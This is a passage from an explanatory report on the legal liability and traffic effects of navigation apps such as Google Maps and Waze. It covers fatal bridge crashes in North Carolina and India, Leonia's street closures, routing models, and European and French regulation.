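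The opposing precedent is *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished the aviation charts, which it considered technical tools like a compass, from the mushroom book, which it likened to a book on how to use a compass. The court added that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might count as a product.

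Google Maps seems closer to the aeronautical chart than to the encyclopedia. Drivers follow it while moving, mostly without reading or weighing the information, and it is useful only if the result is technically accurate. But Jeppesen sold its charts to pilots, who had few alternatives when they could not see the ground, while people using Google's map can usually see the road. The Utah court in *Rosenberg* chose to treat Google as a publisher.

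Recent writing leans toward the product view, with limits. Sanchez (2026) argues that the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* widened the definition of a product to include some intangible things but not services. In *Garcia*, a lawsuit over the chatbot app Character.AI, a federal court in Florida let product claims proceed where they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

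Under that distinction, the Paxson claim makes two complaints. The first is about content, because it alleges that the map showed a nonexistent bridge. The second alleges that Google built a reporting system that let warnings of deadly hazards go unread. That is a complaint about design, which stands a better chance under *Garcia*.

In the Hickory case, however, it may matter little whether Google Maps is a product. A North Carolina statute rules out strict liability in product cases, so the family would have to prove negligence or breach of warranty either way. Classifying the app as a product would mainly help them counter the claim that a publisher owes its readers no duty. In a state with strict liability, the outcome of the same case could depend on that classification.

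### Section 230

Google may also have a defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law that prevents courts from treating an online company as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have read Section 230 broadly for most of its history, but Bergman (2023), a lawyer who represents parents in suits against social media companies, describes growing dissent from that reading.

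The defense works only if the harmful information came from someone else and the claim treats Google as the publisher of that information. Google's best case on the first point is *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), in which locksmiths complained that search companies had put fraudulent competitors on their maps. A federal appeals court held that the companies did not lose the protection by turning other people's address information into map pins. If the Snow Creek bridge came from a county's road data, Google could argue that it had merely displayed someone else's mistake.

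A route is harder to describe as someone else's information. Google's program, not a county, calculated the directions that sent Paxson onto that road. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) supports the family on the second point. Three young men died in a 2017 crash while one of them was using Snapchat's speed feature. The Ninth Circuit let their parents' suit proceed because it concerned the "predictable consequences" of Snap's own design, as quoted in Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). According to the law firm Benesch, the practical test was whether Snap could have met its duty without changing anything its users published, and it could have done so by removing the feature. Similarly, Google could have stopped routing cars over the bridge without taking down anyone's content.

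The analogy has a weakness. Snap's feature allegedly encouraged people to do something dangerous even when it displayed the right speed. Google Maps was dangerous at Snow Creek only because a piece of information was false, which makes the case closer to publishing than *Lemmon* was. *Lemmon* also decided only that the suit could go ahead, and Snap settled it in 2023, so no jury ruled on the design.

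In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the federal appeals court whose region includes North Carolina held that telling a company about harmful posts does not remove its protection under Section 230. The judges feared that companies would otherwise have to investigate every complaint or delete whatever anyone complained about. The resident's reports are central to the family's case if Section 230 does not cover the bridge's appearance on the map, but they would not help at all if it does.

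Courts are also divided over recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court held that a platform's algorithm for choosing videos was the platform's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. By that reasoning, a recommended route would be Google's own expression. Google could then invoke the protections for publishers in *Winter*. The two defenses are in tension because Section 230 requires the information to be someone else's, while *Winter* can protect a publisher's own.

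### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union has settled part of this debate through legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Each member state has to write it into national law. The 1985 directive it replaces does not mention software.

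Under the new rules, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Several details matter for navigation:

- The directive covers software supplied free of charge in the course of business, so it does not matter that drivers pay nothing.
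- A company remains responsible for defects that arise after a sale if they come from updates, or from missing safety updates, under its control. Map apps change constantly, so this could matter more than the state of the app on the day of installation.
- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A family would not have to depend on a phone at the bottom of a creek.
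- Terms of service cannot exclude liability.

The directive does not make every wrong map a defective product. Under its preamble, information as such is not a product, and this includes the contents of e-books and media files. This follows a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the European counterpart of the mushroom case. The court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

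The preamble names the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a digital service that counts as part of the product. A lawyer for an injured driver would argue that data on road closures counts too, because the app cannot work properly without it. Google would reply that the existence of a bridge is information, not part of the product. Courts have not yet decided the question, but the driver's argument seems stronger, since the app uses the map data to choose a route and does not just display it.

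There will also be disputes about which version of an app the new rules cover, because people have been using Google Maps for years. A substantial modification can count as a new product, but it is unclear whether a routine update qualifies.

If Paxson had died in an EU country under these rules, the missing barrier would not have reduced what the map company owed his family. The company would have had to pay in full and then seek a contribution from the owners. His own carelessness could have reduced the award, or eliminated it in a serious case, but a small share of the fault would not automatically have left his family with nothing.

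### The bridge near Bareilly

On November 24, 2024, a car fell from a bridge into the Ramganga river in Uttar Pradesh, killing all three men in it. Nitin and Ajit were brothers, both aged 30, and Amit was 40. Rediff (2024) reported that they were driving from Noida, near Delhi, to a wedding in Faridpur.

Some reports call the bridge unfinished and others collapsed, and both descriptions seem to fit. A police officer said floods earlier that year had brought down the front of the partly built bridge, according to The Tribune's *Misled by GPS, car falls into river in UP's Bareilly; 3 dead*. Local people knew this and avoided the bridge. The men came from elsewhere, and there were no barricades or signs, according to *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps*, a BBC report reprinted by Daily Mirror. Police said Google Maps had led the driver onto the route.

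The Bareilly case closely resembles the one in Hickory, but the bridge near Bareilly had been broken for months rather than nine years, and it is unclear whether anyone had told Google about it.

Police registered a first information report, the document that opens a criminal investigation in India, against four engineers of the state's Public Works Department and unknown people. OHeraldo's *UP Police Book Engineers, Google Maps Official* gives the main charge as Section 105 of the penal code, which punishes culpable homicide not amounting to murder. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison if the person knew the act was likely to cause death but did not intend to cause it. Causing death by negligence is a lesser offense, with a maximum of five years in most cases. The police therefore chose a charge that requires proof of what the engineers knew. Failing to act can be enough for this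 charge under Indian law if the person had a legal duty to act, and engineers in charge of a public bridge plausibly had a duty to block it.

Headlines that described a Google official as one of the accused went further than the police had. According to Deccan Herald, a regional Google Maps officer was under investigation, but the report did not yet include his name. The Standard's *India probes Google Maps after three deaths* (2024) reported that police had questioned an unnamed official from the app and people from the Public Works Department. In a statement carried by LatestLY, Google offered its sympathies to the families and said it was working closely with the authorities.

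The press does not appear to have reported a trial, a conviction or a decision to drop the case since November 2024. A charge of culpable homicide against someone at Google would be difficult to prove, because prosecutors would need evidence that this particular person knew the bridge was broken and had a duty to take it off the map. In the Hickory case the defendant is the company, so the family can combine evidence of what different parts of Google received and recorded.

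Indian commentators also discussed civil claims. The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 lets people seek compensation for a deficient service, but its definition of a service excludes free ones. Outlook Business' *Google Maps' Wrong Direction in UP Accident Triggers Accountability Debate* reports disagreement over whether Google Maps qualifies. One could argue that users provide data in exchange for the service, since their phones supply the speeds used to calculate routes, but the act's wording makes this argument difficult. The EU's new directive avoids the problem by covering software provided free of charge.

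OHeraldo raised another possible defense, Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act. Like Section 230 in the United States, it protects intermediaries, meaning companies that pass on other people's information. An intermediary can lose this protection if it selects or modifies the information, as a program that picks one route out of thousands arguably does. It can also lose the protection by failing to act once it has actual knowledge of unlawful material. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such knowledge must come from a court order or a government notice, so warnings like those from the Hickory resident would probably not count.

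### How the two systems divide the blame

| | Hickory | Bareilly |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeding | Civil lawsuit by the family | Criminal investigation by the police |
| People in charge of the road | Alleged private owners, sued for failing to repair or block it | Four public engineers, named in the police report |
| Map company | Google and Alphabet, sued as companies | One unnamed official, under investigation |
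| Driver | Any proven carelessness could defeat the ordinary negligence claim | Police said the app had led him there |
| Known result | No public ruling or settlement | No reported outcome |

Much of the contrast arises because a criminal investigation took the lead in Bareilly and a civil suit did in Hickory. Both countries allow both types of proceeding. An Indian family can sue for damages, and an American prosecutor can bring charges over a death caused by recklessness. But the police in Bareilly began with the people responsible for the bridge and asked what individuals had known, while the lawyers in Hickory named everyone who might have had a duty and might be able to pay.

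Drivers fare worst under North Carolina's rule, which can leave a driver's family with the entire loss because the driver made a small mistake, even if the owners and the map company made large ones. The police in Bareilly did not blame the driver in their account, though a court deciding on compensation could still have done so.

Given how map errors arise, suing the company also makes more sense than prosecuting an employee. A broken bridge usually stays on the map because no one was assigned to read a certain kind of report, and only the company can assign someone. An employee who faces prison for leaving a broken bridge on the map has a strong reason to mark as closed any road that someone complains about. False closures can also do serious harm, such as by keeping evacuees off a good road.

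None of these rules specifies in advance which roads a map company must exclude, as Leonia, New Jersey, tried to do with its residential streets in 2018. They apply afterward, and deter through the threat of damages or prison. The threat works best if both the road's owner and the map company face it. Suppose the barricade at a broken bridge is missing one day in ten, and the map wrongly shows the bridge as open one day in ten. If the two failures are independent, a driver who follows the map reaches the edge with no barricade in the way on only one day in a hundred. If the law lets the map company rely entirely on the barricade and the company stops tracking closures, the figure rises to one day in ten.

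## Leonia, New Jersey, and traffic on residential streets

Leonia, a New Jersey borough of about 9,200 people, tried to get roads removed from the apps to protect residents rather than drivers. Unlike the directions over Snow Creek, the apps' directions through Leonia followed streets that existed and that cars could use. These routes often saved drivers a few minutes, but the traffic burdened residents who had not asked for a route.

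### The closure of 60 streets

Leonia lies about two and a half miles from the George Washington Bridge, which carries more than 140,000 vehicles into or out of New York City each day. Three exits from Interstate 95 lead into the borough. Commuters who knew the area had long cut through on the borough's main road when the bridge backed up. According to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare*, navigation apps sent more drivers along that route and, once the main roads were full, onto the side streets. One resident, Melissa Soesman, said in CBS News' *Communities fight back against congestion-causing traffic apps* that she sometimes needed 10 or 15 minutes to get out of her driveway.

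The size of the increase is uncertain. Mayor Judah Zeigler told public radio that about 4,000 cars used to enter Leonia during the morning and evening rush, and that this rose to 12,000 when there was trouble at the bridge. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, a Berkeley dissertation (Cabannes, 2022), cites the mayor for a rise on Fort Lee Road from 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 to 14,000 in 2017. The radio figures mostly compare ordinary days with bad ones, and a jam at the bridge would send some drivers through Leonia even if nobody had an app. The growth over three years is better evidence that apps increased traffic, though regional traffic may also have grown for other reasons.

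On January 22, 2018, Leonia closed about 60 side streets to through traffic during rush hours. The closure applied every day, weekends included, between 6 and 10 in the morning and again between 4 and 9 in the evening. Residents hung yellow tags in their cars, and people with business in Leonia could still drive in. Three main roads stayed open to everyone. The penalty was a $200 fine or up to 15 days in jail.

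Leonia had already asked the map companies for help. Zeigler said they could remove the streets only if access to them was restricted, and the ordinance met that condition. Waze, which supports restrictions that apply only at certain hours, changed its map. Police chief Thomas Rowe called the company "extremely helpful and extremely cooperative" in the South China Morning Post's *Little town near New York shuts its streets*. Waze applauded the borough in a statement but added that spreading congestion over public roads "big and small" was a problem older than GPS apps.

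The ordinance thus gave the apps a hard constraint. By May the police had issued no citations, yet Zeigler said that commuters were back on the highway and the main streets. If he was right, the change to the map probably explains much of the shift, because the apps could keep drivers off side streets without police having to turn them back. Fear of the fine may also have helped. Maria Favale, a Leonia resident of nearly 30 years, noticed fewer cars on the first day but wondered whether people were just worried about tickets.

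The closure also hurt people who had nothing to do with the shortcut. In Fox 5 NY's *Leonia's nonresident vehicle ban hurts shops*, florist Jenny Kim said that regular customers from neighboring towns had stopped coming because they did not want to risk a ticket. They were allowed to visit, and the borough soon replaced its "Do Not Enter" signs with milder ones. Olohan's *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'* reported that officials in neighboring Englewood also objected. Some of the traffic that left Leonia's streets presumably went to other towns, which had the same reason to close theirs, as Weehawken, another town near New York, soon did.

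### Why the court struck the ordinance down

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who commuted from Edgewater through Leonia, sued eight days after the closure began. The state's attorney general told the borough in March that the restrictions were "legally invalid", and New Jersey's Department of Transportation joined the case in June. On August 30, 2018, Judge Peter Bariso declared the ordinances void.

Bariso (2018) gave the reasons in *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*. Many of the closed streets meet Grand Avenue, a state road. New Jersey law requires the state's transportation commissioner to approve any local traffic rule that affects a state road, and a regulation defines this to include any rule that applies at an intersection with a state highway or within 500 feet of one. The commissioner had not approved the ordinances.

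The August ruling therefore did not decide whether a town may keep outsiders off its streets. Zeigler said in Associated Press' *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers* that without the streets next to Grand Avenue "there would be no legal issue". But when Leonia asked Judge Bariso to keep the ban for the other streets, he refused because too few would have remained to serve the ordinance's purpose. He added that no state law gave towns the power to create "no through" streets.

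CBS New York's *Judge Rules Against Leonia, N.J.'s Controversial Street Signs* reported that the judge also told Leonia to notify Waze and the other companies, since their maps still showed the streets as closed to outsiders. This was the opposite of the error in Bel-Air, where the map had left out a closure that was in force. The borough's lawyer indicated that officials were in no hurry to take down the signs. Rosa said she would probably write to the companies herself.

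Leonia passed replacement ordinances in September, one covering about 32 streets away from Grand Avenue and another, which needed state approval, covering about 23 streets. In October, Bariso ordered the borough to cover its signs and stop enforcing the restrictions, according to The Press Group's *Englewood ‘In Limbo’ as Leonia Street Fight Continues*. The commissioner then rejected the replacements without examining Leonia's traffic evidence, relying on a 1955 legal opinion. The Appellate Division of New Jersey Superior Court found this review inadequate and sent the case back in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020).

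The commissioner rejected the ordinances again in October 2020, this time after a full review. The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). Leonia had relied on a 1998 traffic study and had not supplied the engineer's certification that the law requires. The commissioner also expected the restrictions to create more traffic problems and hazards.

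The commissioner also found that the state's traffic counts showed the borough's rush-hour patterns were not attributable to drivers leaving the highways and using local streets to reach the bridge, which challenges the usual account of Leonia. Leonia had submitted three years of its own counts and argued that they supported the ban. The ruling includes neither set of numbers, and the court considered only whether the commissioner's decision was reasonable, so her finding does not settle whether these drivers caused the traffic patterns. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the mayor's figures as a measurement of the apps' effect.

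### Minutes saved and minutes lost

When he refused to revive the ban, Bariso wrote that residents simply had to leave for work or school "a few minutes earlier" and that he saw "no tangible harm" apart from the traffic. He thought the ban would hurt the many drivers who crossed Leonia each day more than lifting it would hurt the borough.

He may be right if one counts only time. Zeigler said the apps sent people through side streets to save three minutes. If 2,000 drivers each save three minutes, they save 100 hours. Residents would lose as much time only if 600 of them each waited ten minutes in their driveways.

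That calculation leaves out most of what Leonia complained about. The borough was worried about slower ambulances and fire engines, and about distracted drivers on streets where children walk to school. Counting minutes also doesn't show who is burdened. The drivers accepted the route and could have stayed on the highway, while Soesman could not avoid the traffic at her driveway. However, Bariso was deciding an emergency request, not weighing evidence on these points, and he noted that Leonia had not claimed any harm beyond needing time to fix its paperwork.

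Rosa made a stronger argument against the ban. She said that if every town adopted one, everyone would have to use a highway to get anywhere. That would affect Leonia's residents too, since they presumably drive through other towns.

### Baxter Street, Los Angeles

On Baxter Street, in the Echo Park neighborhood of Los Angeles, residents complained of crashes rather than delays. The street rises about 32 feet for every 100 feet of horizontal distance, and drivers near the top see only sky through the windshield. In the Los Angeles Times' *On one of L.A.'s steepest streets, an app-driven frenzy of spinouts* (2018), residents said apps had made the street a rush-hour alternative to jammed Glendale Boulevard.

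Some drivers stopped on the slope and tried to back down while others were coming up behind them. In the rain, cars skidded and spun. Jason Luther said one went through his garden and two fences and ended up hanging backward over his driveway. Robbie Adams's garden wall was knocked down twice, and a car hit his wife's car in their driveway. Another resident said in Fox 11's *Echo Park residents say navigation apps worsen Baxter Street problems* that the app showed the street as a straight line, with no hint of the hill.

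Here the driver could also be a victim. An app that ranks routes by travel time accounts for a steep hill only if the hill slows the cars that report their speeds. Locals who know the street may drive it quickly, and the speeds their phones report would then make it look like a good route for a stranger.

Adams said he had written to Waze to suggest removing Baxter as a shortcut, or at least marking it as hazardous in wet weather. By his account, the company replied that it could not, because this would mean changing the algorithm "in a weird way". His account is secondhand, but it fits what Leonia's mayor heard. Waze could take a street off the app because of a legal restriction, but not because someone described it as dangerous.

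In May 2018, the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT, 2018) announced that Baxter Street would become one-way in opposite directions on either side of North Alvarado Street. Traffic could then leave the intersection along Baxter in both directions but could no longer drive straight through on Baxter. The department also banned right turns from Alvarado onto Baxter between 4 and 7 p.m. on weekdays and said it would send the changes to navigation companies. It confirmed that traffic had increased and that people had reported many crashes, but it did not say how many or blame the apps.

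### A model with two kinds of drivers

Residents can see that a street is busier, but not why. In *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications* (2016), Berkeley researchers Thai, Laurent and Bayen approached the question with a model that divides drivers into two classes. Routed users follow an app along the route with the shortest travel time. Non-routed users know little about side streets or current traffic, so they prefer large roads, which they perceive as safer and faster. The researchers applied the model to a road map of Los Angeles and varied the share of routed users to see how miles driven and traffic on local roads changed.

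The earlier example of a town street (60x minutes) and a highway (40 + 20(1 − x) minutes) shows how such a model works. Suppose that drivers without an app never use the street. With 1,000 drivers, the results are:

| Drivers with an app | Cars on the street | Minutes by street | Minutes by highway | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | 60 | 60 |
| 25% | 250 | 15 | 55 | 45 |
| 50% | 500 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
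| 75% | 750 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 100% | 750 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

All app users take the residential street until three quarters of drivers have an app. Traffic is then at user equilibrium, and further adoption changes nothing. Until that point, traffic on the street grows as more drivers use the app. The average trip is shortest when half of drivers use it, but the street already carries 500 additional cars by then.

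Each app user also saves less time as adoption rises. Taking the street saves a driver 40 minutes at 25% adoption and nothing at 75%. Cabannes found something similar in a simulation of Los Angeles, where one side road stopped being a shortcut once more than 35% of drivers used apps. Beyond that point, a driver would lose no time by staying on the highway, but the diverted traffic remains on the side road.

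The model cannot prove that apps cause cut-through traffic, because it assumes that drivers without an app keep to the large roads. Under that assumption, adding app users can only move cars toward the small roads.

### Traffic counts beside Interstate 210

Cabannes looked for the effect in real traffic along Interstate 210, east of Los Angeles. Using vehicle counts from detectors in the road, he compared the median flow on weekday evenings in March of each year. At an exit in Arcadia that apps commonly recommended in 2017, about three times as many cars left the freeway that year as in 2014. At another exit nearby, the flow rose by half.

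Travel times fit the same explanation. On one afternoon in March 2014, the freeway and four parallel routes took almost the same time between 4 and 5 p.m., as one would expect near user equilibrium. From 2014 to 2015, the parallel routes became about 20% slower at rush hour, while the freeway still took around 15 minutes. Cabannes warns that some irregularities in the 2014 data may be errors.

Cabannes thinks growing demand for trips to Arcadia is unlikely to explain all of the threefold increase. But the ramp detector counts cars without recording where they go. Some of these drivers may have been going to new shops or homes, and others may have found the shortcut without an app. Equal travel times don't prove that apps caused the increase either, because commuters can learn from experience which road is faster. A comparison with similar exits that the apps did not recommend would have strengthened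 the case.

Data that follow individual vehicles can identify through traffic. Cabannes cites a study of Fremont, California, which found that 10% of the afternoon rush-hour traffic expected on Interstate 680 in 2019 was using two local roads instead. In nearby Pleasanton, through traffic made up 84% of all vehicles on one residential street in 2016. These data don't show which drivers were following an app, and Pleasanton was already fighting cut-through traffic in 2000, before navigation apps existed.

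The Fremont figure shows why a small diversion matters so much to residents. A freeway lane carries about 2,000 vehicles an hour, so four lanes carry 8,000. If 10% of them leave, the freeway has 800 fewer vehicles an hour, and its drivers may hardly notice. American engineers design local city streets for about 700 vehicles a day, according to Cabannes. If all the diverted vehicles used one such street, it would receive more traffic in an hour than it was designed to carry in a day.

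### What 90 news articles show

In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) screened 3,052 press articles from 2010 to 2023 and kept 90, each about a different local problem that the article attributed to navigation technology. More than half came from the United Kingdom and about a third from the United States. Congestion was the most common complaint (34 articles), followed by heavy trucks on unsuitable roads (21). Nine articles described accidents.

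These numbers show what residents and reporters complain about, but not how often apps cause trouble. The researchers excluded stories about shortcuts that did not mention navigation technology, so every article in the collection blames the technology. They also acknowledge that Leonia's fame may have skewed the sample.

Of 26 remedies that governments had tried, the articles described 19 as successful, or 73%. (The paper prints 59%, which is 19 out of all 32 remedies.) Of six that residents had tried themselves, such as homemade signs or reports of fake accidents, only one worked. This fits what happened in Leonia and on Baxter Street, where the map changed after the government acted. A remedy counted as successful if an article said it was, often soon after it began, so Leonia's ban would have counted as a success in the spring of 2018.

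### Simulations in which apps concentrate traffic

Some newer evidence seems to contradict all this. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) simulated morning rush hours in Florence, Milan and Rome in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*. They took typical trips from GPS data and got routes for them from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. In each simulation, a randomly chosen share of the vehicles, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, followed the recommended routes. They ran each setting ten times.

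When every vehicle followed an app, the number of road segments with any traffic fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome, depending on the app. Traffic moved toward highways and other large roads, which make up about 6% of the network. Their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome. If apps have this effect, they should take cars off most residential streets.

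Much of the disagreement comes from what each study assumes about drivers without an app. In the Berkeley model, they stay on the large roads. In the Italian simulations, the program multiplies the travel time of each road segment by a random number, between 1 and 5 in the main results, and drivers take the route that is fastest according to these distorted times. Such drivers scatter over many small streets, so replacing them with app users moves traffic back to the large roads. Neither assumption is a measurement of how people drove before apps. The Berkeley assumption seems closer to how commuters drive on a long highway trip, where they follow the signs, and the Italian one to how people drive around a city they know fairly well.

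The simulations also leave out the days when Leonia's traffic was worst. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates so that the apps would use typical traffic and ignore accidents and road works. An app could keep drivers on main roads on most days, when those roads are usually fastest, but send heavy traffic through a neighborhood when an accident blocks the bridge. Waze, the app that residents blame most often, was not in the study because it offered no public access to its routes.

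Even on the same day, traffic can use fewer roads and still overwhelm a street. Suppose 900 of 1,000 drivers take the highway and the other 100 spread over 20 side streets, five to a street. If an app then shows all 100 the same shortcut and they take it, traffic on that street becomes 20 times as heavy. The number of side streets in use falls from 20 to 1, which would count as concentration in the Italian study.

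Routing traffic onto main roads also affects the people who live near them. In the Italian study, Cornacchia and colleagues note that neighborhoods near highways and major roads, often on the edge of the city, would get more noise and pollution. Leonia's main roads also have homes along them, and the town sent commuters past those homes when it moved them back to the main roads.

### Injuries

None of these studies measures injuries on residential streets. The Berkeley model calculates traffic, the detectors beside Interstate 210 count cars, and Schade and colleagues count articles. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest studying crashes in future work and cite earlier research in which some routing strategies reduced accident risk.

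Press reports often mention a woman who died after a school bus struck and dragged her in Leonia in 2014, on a day when trouble at the bridge had filled the town with traffic. According to Cabannes, the collision happened on Fort Lee Road, a larger road rather than a side street. The bus presumably had its own fixed route, so an app could have contributed only by making the traffic heavier.

Schade and colleagues quote a figure from The Guardian that vehicles in London are 17% more likely, per mile driven, to kill or seriously injure a pedestrian on minor roads than on major ones. If that holds for diverted cars, moving them from major to minor roads would raise the number of pedestrians they are expected to kill or seriously injure by 17% for the same mileage. But the figure is an average over all minor roads and drivers. The risk may be lower than average from cars crawling bumper to bumper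 past Soesman's driveway, and much higher from a stranger speeding over the top of Baxter Street.

Leonia's ban would have made a reasonable experiment, since it began and ended on known dates. Researchers could compare crashes on the 60 streets before, during and after the ban with crashes on the main roads and in nearby towns. But there would be few crashes to compare. If the streets normally had 15 injury crashes in nine months, chance alone would often move that number up or down by four, so only a large effect would stand out. A convincing study would have to combine data from many towns.

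### A false closure in Scotland

In September 2026, a false report of a closure on the A9, the main road between Perth and Inverness, sent traffic through villages in Perthshire. The diversion harmed residents, as the traffic in Leonia did, but unlike Leonia's side streets, it didn't benefit drivers. They lost time because the A9 was open.

Wrongly marking a road as closed can do more harm than getting its travel time wrong. If an app overestimates the time on a main road by ten minutes, it will still recommend that road when the alternative actually takes 20 minutes longer. If the map wrongly shows the main road as closed, the app will choose the alternative even if it takes an hour longer.

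Probe data could expose such an error. If 1,000 vehicles an hour normally use a road and 40% of the drivers follow an app that wrongly shows it as closed, 600 will still drive along it at full speed. Data from phones in those cars would show that the road is open, and Waze uses this kind of evidence to suspend closures automatically. But the more drivers follow the app, the fewer remain on the road to provide that evidence. If every driver followed it, the road would be empty and the data would appear to confirm the closure.

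It would be sensible for navigation companies to check with the road authority before diverting thousands of drivers around a reported closure, and to require stronger evidence for the closure of a trunk road than of a minor road. The check must be quick, because in Los Angeles slow verification of real closures kept drivers heading toward a fire.

### Turn bans and street design

Many towns have used turn bans, which usually don't need a separate rule for outsiders. Fremont banned certain turns during commuting hours, and the Sherman Oaks neighborhood of Los Angeles put up no-turn signs. In Echo Park, resident Todd Walker preferred a ban on left turns from 4 to 7 p.m. on weekdays to an all-day ban, because local people could still turn left during the rest of the day.

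Another approach is to make the street slower. Kelcie Ralph, an urban planner at Rutgers University, suggested this for Leonia in *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018). Barriers that divert cars, narrower streets and one-way sections would lengthen the trip until apps no longer recommended it. Because these measures increase the actual travel time, they need no cooperation from the map companies and also affect drivers who do not use an app.

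Residents have to drive on the slower street too. Cabannes illustrates the problem with a simplified version of Fremont, in which 20 units of commuter traffic can take a freeway or a local road and one unit of residents needs the local road. The city can add a delay to that road, for example with speed bumps or a lower speed limit. His equations give these results:

| Measure | Commuters on the local road | Commuter's trip | Resident's trip |
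|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 5 minutes of added delay | 3 | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20 minutes of added delay | 0 | 28 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Ban on through traffic | 0 | 28 minutes | 4 minutes |

With five minutes of delay, a quarter of the commuters leave, but residents' trips take three minutes longer than before. Removing every commuter this way would double a resident's trip. A ban that applies only to through traffic is far better for residents, which explains why Leonia tried one despite the legal risk. These numbers are invented, and the model measures quiet and safety only by the number of cars. Residents may gladly accept a slower trip if fewer strangers drive past their children.

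Charging drivers to use a street could also separate commuters from residents. San Francisco planned to charge $5 or $10 to drive down the crooked part of Lombard Street, which was crowded with tourists. California's governor vetoed the bill that would have allowed the charge, saying that the road should be open to people "regardless of their ability to pay".

### French and European rules

These measures all change the street or its legal status, but France has also regulated the apps. A climate law of August 2021 added Article L. 1115-8-1 to the country's Transport Code. It prohibits navigation services from suggesting routes that lead to mass use of secondary roads not meant for heavy through traffic, unless traffic authorities have planned for it. It also requires services to inform users about restrictions on heavy trucks, the second most common complaint in the articles that Schade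 and colleagues collected.

The French rule concerns the combined effect of many routes, so a company that lawfully sends one car down a village street may break it by sending a thousand in a morning. An ordinary routing program handles each request separately and does not track how many drivers it has already sent down a road. To comply, a company would have to keep that count or give secondary roads a penalty large enough to keep most through traffic away. A fixed penalty can fail on days with the worst traffic, as it can with dirt tracks.

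A regulator would also have to decide whether "mass use" refers to one company's recommendations or to the traffic as a whole. If four competing companies each send 200 cars an hour down the same street, each may regard its own share as modest even though residents get 800 cars an hour in total.

There is little evidence of compliance. In 2022, Cabannes named streets in Lyon, Bordeaux and Meudon that some drivers were using to avoid congested highways. The law had already passed, but the government did not issue its implementing decree until that August, and Cabannes did not record which app, if any, had recommended the streets. Researchers could test compliance better by requesting thousands of rush-hour routes around these places, including on days with accidents, and comparing them with traffic counts. Cornacchia and colleagues have shown that researchers can collect routes on that scale.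 Counting how many drivers received a recommendation would require the companies' records. Cabannes reports that France has also required apps to share traffic data, though he expects privacy concerns to limit what they can share.

European Union law relies more on information than on bans. A 2022 regulation on real-time traffic information, which has applied since January 2025, covers the exchange of machine-readable data on closures, access restrictions and traffic circulation plans, which set out where authorities want traffic to go. If the local authority has drawn up and published a plan, an app has the information it would need to keep through traffic out of a village.

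The EU's Digital Services Act may also apply. It requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, including risks to public security and well-being, and the European Commission designated Google Maps as one of these platforms in 2023. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that simulations like theirs could help authorities make specific requests to the companies, for instance about traffic near schools and hospitals. The residents of a single street would probably struggle to show that their traffic is a systemic risk, though a country with hundreds of such streets would have a better case.

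## Google's ten-city rerouting experiment

The French law requires navigation companies to consider how many drivers they send down the same road. Google has tested a similar approach, though to relieve congestion rather than to protect villages. For six months, Google Maps put the flow of traffic ahead of individual drivers' time by steering some drivers in ten American cities away from congested roads, even when those roads were slightly faster for them. *Nature Cities* published the results in June 2026.

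### A penalty on congested segments

Google Research engineers Arora and Kreidieh (2026) write in *The power of collaboration* that the team picked ten cities based on their congestion and how much reliable traffic data was available. These included Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago, Seattle, Atlanta and Salt Lake City. In each city, the team selected about 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or very heavy traffic at peak times, then added a penalty to those segments in the routing program.

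The size of the penalty limits the delay. With a 2-minute penalty on a freeway segment, the program may recommend a similar road that takes 1 minute longer, but not one estimated to take more than 2 minutes longer. The limit is higher if the original route crosses several penalized segments, because the penalties add up. A driver could lose more time than the limit if the estimate for the alternative was wrong. As a further safeguard, the program favored alternatives with similar travel times and types of road.

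Google recommended a different route for under 2% of the trips it observed. Most trips presumably either did not cross the chosen segments or had no comparable alternative.

### Why Google switched whole cities

Companies usually test a change to an app by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. This works badly for traffic because the two groups share the roads. Cornacchia and colleagues mention the same problem in their simulations of Italian cities, where vehicles that followed an app inevitably affected those that did not.

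The example of the town street and the highway shows how misleading such a comparison can be. At user equilibrium, 750 of 1,000 drivers take the street, and every trip lasts 45 minutes. Suppose an app moves 50 drivers from the street to the highway:

| | Minutes by street | Minutes by highway | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| After moving 50 drivers | 42 | 46 | 43.2 |

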